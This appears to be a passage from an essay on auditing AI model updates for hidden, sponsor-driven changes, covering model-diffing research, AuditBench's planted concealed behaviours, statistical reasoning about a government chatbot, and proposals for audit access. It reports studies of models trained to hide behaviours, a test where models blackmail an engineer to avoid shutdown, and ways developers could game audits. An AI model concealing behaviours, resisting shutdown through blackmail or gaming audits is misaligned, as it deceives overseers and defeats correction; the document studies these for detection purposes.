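A much simpler comparison can reveal what a developer trained a model on, if the training was narrow enough. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave a model and its retrained version the same 10,000 pieces of random web text. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few words, then found the words that this average most resembled. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high", although the web text was unrelated to finance.

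They also exaggerated the difference and added it back into the retrained model. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial model wrote about tripling risk to increase returns.

Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 models had been trained for. It identified at least the general subject for 91 percent of them after asking up to five questions. An agent without the clues managed 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The traces are probably so clear because every training example had the same subject, so the model learned to keep that subject active all the time.

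In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found traces of retraining without looking inside the models. They used the scores from which a model calculates its next-word probabilities. At about 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts, they subtracted the old model's score for every possible next word from the new model's. They then listed the 100 words whose scores rose most at each position and identified the words that appeared most often in these lists.

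One test of this method used a model that researchers had taught 52 false beliefs about what AI raters prefer and then trained to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. "Chocolate" appeared near the top of the count, and a single pass produced words related to about a third of the 52 beliefs. The choice of text affected which beliefs showed up. A belief about Spanish answers left a trace in Spanish or multilingual text, so an auditor who suspects that a model behaves differently in Chinese should include Chinese text.

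### AuditBench

These successes involve different models and tasks, so they are hard to compare. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a common test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours and was trained not to admit to it. Several of the behaviours resemble steering. One version subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, another is sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work for Anthropic.

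An AI investigator questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, so the scores are generous. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model writes many fragments of text for the altered model to continue, without the usual conversation format.

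Tools that read or changed internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only the model's text. On the easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They helped in particular cases. For one version that was sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder increased successes from 1 to 8 in 16 attempts, because it showed features about regulation and prompted the investigator to ask about it. But two text-only tools succeeded 15 times.

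The favouritism towards Anthropic's staff depended on who was asking, so the investigator rarely found it in ordinary chat, and no internal tool helped. The successful method was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked for Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated employees of different companies.

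The investigator in these tests had only the altered model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used AuditBench to test two methods that also use the original model. One isolates the strongest pattern in the changes to the weights, and the other exaggerates the differences between the two models' word scores. Both did much better than earlier methods on versions trained on documents describing the behaviour. On versions trained on example conversations, the weight-based method hardly improved on the baseline.

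Another method is better suited to checking for a suspected behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training between 3 and 25 percent of a model's weights on a particular behaviour. This brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it, and it distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B. Training too many weights removes the difference, presumably because any model then learns the behaviour.

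### Which methods work on closed models?

Most of the methods that use internal activity are out of reach for someone auditing ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Use on a closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Diffing agent | Both versions, available for new questions | Yes, until the company withdraws the old version |
| Grouped descriptions, side-effects pipeline | Both versions' answers to the same prompts | Yes, including with archived answers |
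| Diff Mining | Both versions' scores for every possible next word | Rarely |
| Activation differences, crosscoders | Both versions' internal activity | Only if the company gives access |

Diff Mining is hard to use through an API, because APIs that return probabilities usually do so only for the few most likely next words. The words that reveal a model's training may be much further down the list. Even "chocolate" can become much more likely in a text about tax law and still be a very unlikely next word.

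Models with downloadable weights avoid these problems because anyone with enough computing power can rerun a known version (*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, 2026).

For closed models, the best substitute for access to the old version is an archive of its answers, provided that the archive covers far more than politics. The auditor can search one part of the archive for differences from the new version's answers and keep the rest to confirm them, but can't ask the old model follow-up questions.

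### From planted behaviours to a real retraining

All these methods have done best on models that researchers altered for testing, usually by training them on one subject. A developer's ordinary update covers thousands of subjects. Minder and colleagues found that the traces they relied on faded when they mixed unrelated text into the training. With equal amounts of relevant and unrelated text, their agent no longer reliably identified even the general subject. They found few or no traces after broad post-training. Diff Mining continued to give useful clues with twice as much unrelated text as relevant text, but that mixture is still far narrower than a commercial update.

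The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily others can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to show one of three habits, such as favouring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each habit was about equally strong in every version. The internal tools still succeeded far more often on some versions than on others. Versions that learned the habit as part of normal post-training were often among the hardest to read, and versions that learned it by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still.

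In AuditBench too, results depended heavily on how the models were trained. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours that emerge from broad training may be harder to find than the ones they planted.

An auditor of a real update also faces many true differences and, unlike researchers who planted one as a test, doesn't know in advance which ones matter. In the comparisons of Gemini versions, the methods found differences in the use of tables and emojis and a tendency to use the name Elias Thorne, but nobody knows which differences they missed.

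Some sponsor-driven edits would be much easier to find than others. If an owner complains and engineers quickly retrain the model on a few hundred examples about one subject, the result will resemble the planted models, and an auditor may be able to read the traces that the training left inside it. Minder and colleagues could still detect narrow training when they compared the final model with the raw text predictor that existed before any post-training. If the developer instead changes the guidelines for its raters and the new preference spreads through the next full round of post-training, experiments by Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the same slant could be much harder to detect in the model's internals. The auditor would then have to find it in the model's answers.

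## Can outsiders establish who a change was made for?

Suppose an auditor compares two versions of a model and finds that the new one describes the developer's largest investor more favorably. The investor may have demanded the change, employees may have made it without being asked, or nobody may have intended it. The model's answers could look the same in each case, so the auditor needs to work out what else each explanation predicts.

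| Explanation | What else the auditor should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor ordered the change | A change soon after a complaint, mainly on the subject of the complaint | Equally large changes on subjects that don't concern the sponsor |
| Staff guessed what the sponsor wanted | Changes wherever the sponsor's views are well known, even without a complaint | A change on a subject where staff didn't know the sponsor's view |
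| Unrelated training had a side effect | A change that arrives with new weights, along with other shifts, some of them unwelcome to the sponsor | A change that comes from the system prompt alone |
| The model used new source material | Similar shifts in rival models, or a shift that disappears when search is off | No shift in rivals that use the same sources |
| The developer corrected a real error | Better evidence for the new answer, and repairs to similar errors that had helped the sponsor | New errors, or repairs in only one direction |

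An auditor who sees only a model's answers can rarely tell whether a sponsor ordered a change or staff guessed that the sponsor would want it. Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would have read the same whether Musk had ordered it or, as xAI said, an employee had added it without asking. Outsiders can therefore have good evidence that a change was made for a sponsor without knowing whether the sponsor asked for it.

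The explanations can also combine. A training run might accidentally make a model kinder to an investor, and staff who notice might keep the change because it pleases the investor. Their decision would fail the reversal test if they would have fixed an equally large shift against the investor.

### How far do the effects of training spread?

Side effects are especially hard to rule out, because nobody can reliably predict how far the effects of value training will spread. Anthropic had this problem when it tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests, such as one where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent, but it fell to about 3 percent when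 the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics.

Training on situations like the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. In a different set of examples, Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas and never faced one itself. Training on these examples matched the best test results with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and Claude also behaved better in a broader assessment.

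In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A change confined to one subject is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate favouritism than it seems. For example, a developer might want its model to be fairer to every company, but train it on complaints that happen to be mostly about the developer's largest investor. If the training generalizes poorly, the model may become fairer only to that investor.

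A shift in a model's behaviour can also come from an edit on a different subject or from an earlier stage of training. Pope and colleagues found that editing a fact about Tirana made a model drift into Soviet politics. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. Someone who inspected only the last stage of training would find no difference between the two models.

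Kutasov and colleagues tested for misconduct, not political slant, so their results don't show how often a model drifts towards a sponsor by accident. The results do make a developer's denial that it intended a change more believable. The developer may not know the cause either. According to Lindsey, unwanted behaviour by Claude and other systems has created a growing need for forensic investigation, even inside the companies that trained them.

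### Comparing the sponsor's topics with others

An auditor can rule out many general side effects with difference-in-differences, which compares the change on the sponsor's topics with the change on control topics. Suppose the auditor writes 500 factual questions about the investor and 500 equally difficult ones about companies unconnected to the developer. The results below are invented.

| Questions about | Old version correct | New version correct | Change |
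|---|---|---|---|
| The investor | 92% | 84% | −8 points |
| Other companies | 93% | 94% | +1 point |

The difference between the two changes is

(84 − 92) − (94 − 93) = −9 points.

Judging by the control questions, the update would normally have raised accuracy by one point. Accuracy about the investor instead fell by eight points, leaving it nine points lower than expected. With 500 questions in each set, the 95 percent confidence interval for this excess fall is about 4 to 14 points. With only 100, it would run from a 20-point excess fall to a 2-point excess rise, so the auditor couldn't be confident that the update had affected the investor's topics in particular.

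The calculation assumes that accuracy would have changed by the same amount on both sets without some special cause. Earlier versions of the model can help check this. If accuracy on both sets rose by about a point in each of the last three updates, the assumption is reasonable. But if answers about the investor had already been getting worse for a year, the latest fall may only continue that trend.

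The calculation also assumes that whatever affected the investor's topics did not affect the controls. If engineers had told the model to be vague about every company's finances, accuracy would have fallen on both sets and the calculation would miss most of the edit. Accuracy could also fall because the facts changed. If the investor replaced its chief executive and sold a division during the year, questions about it would be harder to answer, whatever the developer did.

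The auditor should choose both sets of questions before seeing any results, mark both versions by the same rules and count refusals separately.

Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend placebo controls to distinguish an intervention's effect from general drift. The auditor could repeat the calculation for 20 unrelated companies, treating each as if it were the investor. If nothing special had happened to the investor, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of showing the largest fall of the 21 companies.

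If a nine-point fall in accuracy passed these checks, a correction would be very unlikely and a general side effect unlikely. An order, a guess by staff, poor new sources and badly generalized training would all remain possible. The direction of the new errors would help to choose between them. If most of the wrong answers leave out the investor's fines or exaggerate its profits, a wish to please the investor becomes more plausible. If they make the investor look worse about as often as better, the model has probably lost some of its knowledge.

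### Weighing the America.gov evidence

Nobody has published a controlled comparison of this kind for America.gov, the US government chatbot that contradicted Trump and then refused some political questions. There are only a few clues, which an auditor can combine using odds. The auditor first estimates how likely one explanation is compared with another, then multiplies those odds by each clue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue would be if the first explanation were true than if the second were.

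Here the first explanation is that somebody changed the chatbot to protect Trump. The second is that the refusals had some other cause, such as chance or an ordinary rule against political discussion. The numbers in the table are illustrative guesses, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Clue | Multiply by | Odds that the change protected Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1:1 |
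| The refusals began on the day the answers embarrassed Trump | 3 | 3:1 |
| They covered subjects on which the chatbot had contradicted him | 4 | 12:1 |
| The chatbot still contradicted some of his other claims | 1/2 | 6:1 |

Odds of 6:1 correspond to a probability of about 86 percent. The timing deserves some weight. The Straits Times reports that Democratic lawmakers quickly promoted the chatbot's answers. Senator Adam Schiff, for example, posted a screenshot on launch day. Katz (2026), in *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, had reported the refusals by about 3:20 that afternoon, Washington time. About two hours later, Raw Story published the White House's promise that the chatbot would be "updated", so the promise may refer to a change that officials had already made.

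However, multiplying by 3 and then by 4 treats the timing and the topics as independent clues, which they aren't. If officials noticed the news coverage and added an ordinary rule against political discussion that afternoon, that one decision would explain both why the refusals began on launch day and why they covered the 2020 election, which reporters were asking about. An auditor who has already counted the timing should give the topics much less weight.

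If the timing and the topics together are worth 5 instead of 12, the calculation becomes

1 × 5 × 1/2 = 2.5, or odds of 2.5:1.

The probability that somebody was protecting Trump falls from about 86 percent to about 71 percent, and the probability of another cause rises from 14 to 29 percent. Both calculations use the same evidence, but the first counted part of it twice, which is easy to do when a dozen news reports describe the events of one afternoon.

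The starting odds matter too. Someone who initially thought an innocent cause three times as likely would finish slightly below even odds. Lotz quotes Rumman Chowdhury, founding director of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, as saying that the varying answers could result from chance, but that the chatbot's guardrails could also be keeping it "ideologically aligned with what the president or his party wants". The chatbot declined to share its internal instructions.

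Later reports add clues but need the same care. In *Trump's A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies' words*, Schrader (2026) asked the chatbot in October whether Trump had ever been sued over art. It called the president "a private individual" and declined to answer. The reply looks protective of Trump, although a privacy rule could produce the same reply about anyone. Even if the aim was to protect him, this was another refusal about Trump from the same chatbot, so multiplying the odds by another 4 would be a mistake.

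### Which documents reveal a motive?

Documents can show who asked for a change and why, which is very hard to work out from a model's answers. The list below ranks kinds of documents by how well they usually reveal a motive.

| Document | Why it helps | Closest real example | Weakness of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Court records | A court can compel sworn testimony and internal messages that the developer would not have chosen to release | Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Meta | A settlement replaced the trial, and the companies' motives never came before a jury |
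| 2. Staff testimony | Several independent accounts can reveal what people knew before a decision | Interviews with OpenAI employees about the flattering GPT-4o update | Witnesses can misremember or have loyalties and grudges |
| 3. Contracts | The terms show what a sponsor can demand | US federal purchasing rules on "ideological neutrality" | General terms don't show why a vendor made a particular edit |
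| 4. Published change logs | A dated entry fixes when the change happened and what reason the developer gave | xAI's July 2025 note on Grok's searches for Musk's views | The developer wrote the explanation itself |

A document can rank much higher or lower than this in a particular case. A contract that told a developer to stop mentioning a customer's safety record would be almost conclusive, but no such contract has emerged in the documented cases. Testimony from a company executive, like xAI's account of the February 2025 instruction, is weaker than testimony from several employees who have nothing to gain. The owner's public statements can be stronger evidence than any of these. For example, Musk's "Working on it" connected him to a specific answer before anyone had changed it.

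Internal change records are far more useful than published ones, because staff write them for each other as they make the changes. They can also help clear a developer, as Amazon's internal documents about Alexa's pro-Harris answer did. A court-ordered copy of a developer's internal edit log, including who requested each edit, would probably be the best evidence of motive an outsider could get.

Public records requests may help when a government runs its own chatbot. Reporters can ask the General Services Administration, which runs America.gov, for its emails and contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, though exemptions for internal deliberations may keep the most relevant messages secret. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's use of AI.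 Their request concerns Trump's own conversations, so it wouldn't reveal who configured America.gov.

Outsiders can sometimes link a change to a public order. Schrader found that America.gov's chatbot had replaced wording from the National Endowment for the Arts, a federal agency, with the term "Super Intelligence". On the day the site launched, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use that term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The order is the likely source of the new wording, whether somebody told the chatbot to follow it or the chatbot picked up the term from government websites. By contrast, no published document explains the refusals about the 2020 election.

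### Will the White House accord's auditors look?

That day Trump also signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), the audits are to be independent, but the accord is only "morally binding".

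As reported, these terms concern the safety of the most advanced models and don't commit anyone to auditing political answers, though the details could still change that. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

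Even an audit limited to internal controls could produce evidence about steering. xAI blamed the South Africa episode on a prompt edit that had bypassed its review process. An auditor checking for such edits would look at who can change a system prompt and who approved each change. The same records could show whether an owner or official had asked for a change. The public would benefit only if the auditor were free to publish the findings.

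The auditors' independence is another problem. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter requirements, but the question is still a good one because the companies hire the auditors who are supposed to judge them. The government isn't a neutral supervisor on political questions either, because it can be a sponsor itself.

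### What better access would look like

Outsiders would gain most from access to old versions, which companies now routinely withdraw. A developer could keep each major version for several years, along with its system prompt, filters and search settings, and let approved auditors use it. If a new suspicion arose, such as one about an investor who arrived after the developer retired the old model, an auditor could then ask that model new questions instead of relying on those somebody had saved.

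Archiving versions from different stages of training would be even better. Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest using these intermediate versions to find out when the cause of a shift first appears. If a model began to favour the investor only after training on human raters' preferences, the raters' guidelines would be an obvious place to look. But outsiders would also need to check earlier stages, because the experiment by Li and colleagues shows that documents used earlier in training can determine how a model responds to later training.

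A change log would record what an archive can't. For each edit, it should list the date, who asked for it, the part of the system that changed, the subjects affected, the evidence of an error and the tests that followed. The Oversight Board's proposal that companies publish requests from governments could be extended to requests from owners, advertisers and large customers. America.gov needs such a log too. Lotz reports that a new version, planned for early 2027, will let people complete forms and applications through the site, so unexplained changes would affect more than answers about politics.

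A developer that can't publish an entry in full could still prove later that it hadn't rewritten it:

1. On the day of the edit, staff write the complete entry, including who requested the change, and add a long random number.
2. Software calculates a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters even one letter of the entry.
3. The developer publishes only the hash and the date. The random number prevents outsiders from discovering the entry by testing guesses.
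4. If an auditor or court later obtains the entry, it recalculates the hash and checks that the two codes match.

This protects against later changes to the record, but not against false entries made at the time. An owner can also make a request by telephone and leave staff to record it as a quality improvement. Anyone who wrote a false entry would at least risk being contradicted by colleagues, who might testify under oath.

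Auditors need protection as well as access. A developer can close the account of a researcher who sends thousands of suspicious questions, or threaten to sue for breach of its terms of use. An access agreement should rule out both for auditors who follow agreed security rules. The developer could check a draft report for factual errors and confidential details, but it shouldn't be able to veto the findings. The auditor's judgment would be easier to trust if someone other than the developer paid for the work.

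### What developers could object to

Developers have legitimate reasons to show some material only to auditors who have agreed to keep it confidential. Rater guidelines and training methods are valuable to competitors, and a detailed description of a safety filter could help people get around it. These reasons do little to justify hiding the name of an investor who asked for a change, because that name reveals nothing about how the model works.

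Cost is a more serious objection to archives than to logs. Storing a model's weights is fairly cheap, but keeping an old model ready at any time occupies expensive chips that could serve paying customers. Auditors don't need constant access, though. A comparison using 1,000 questions, with ten answers to each, requires 10,000 answers from the old version, which a company could produce in one scheduled session. Small developers might still find this burdensome, so a requirement could apply only to models with many users.

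The best-supported objection is that a developer who knows the audit questions can train its model to do well on them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations like those in a test can make problems harder to detect without reducing them much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with other methods. A model could likewise learn to answer 500 known questions about an investor accurately and still flatter the investor everywhere else.

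Auditors can keep their questions secret, but then neither the developer nor the public can check whether the questions were fair. A reasonable compromise is to publish the questions after each audit and write new ones for the next, while keeping a small set secret to measure change over time. A developer might also recognize an auditor's account and route its questions to a better-behaved version of the model. To detect this, the auditor should ask some of the same questions from ordinary accounts and compare the answers.
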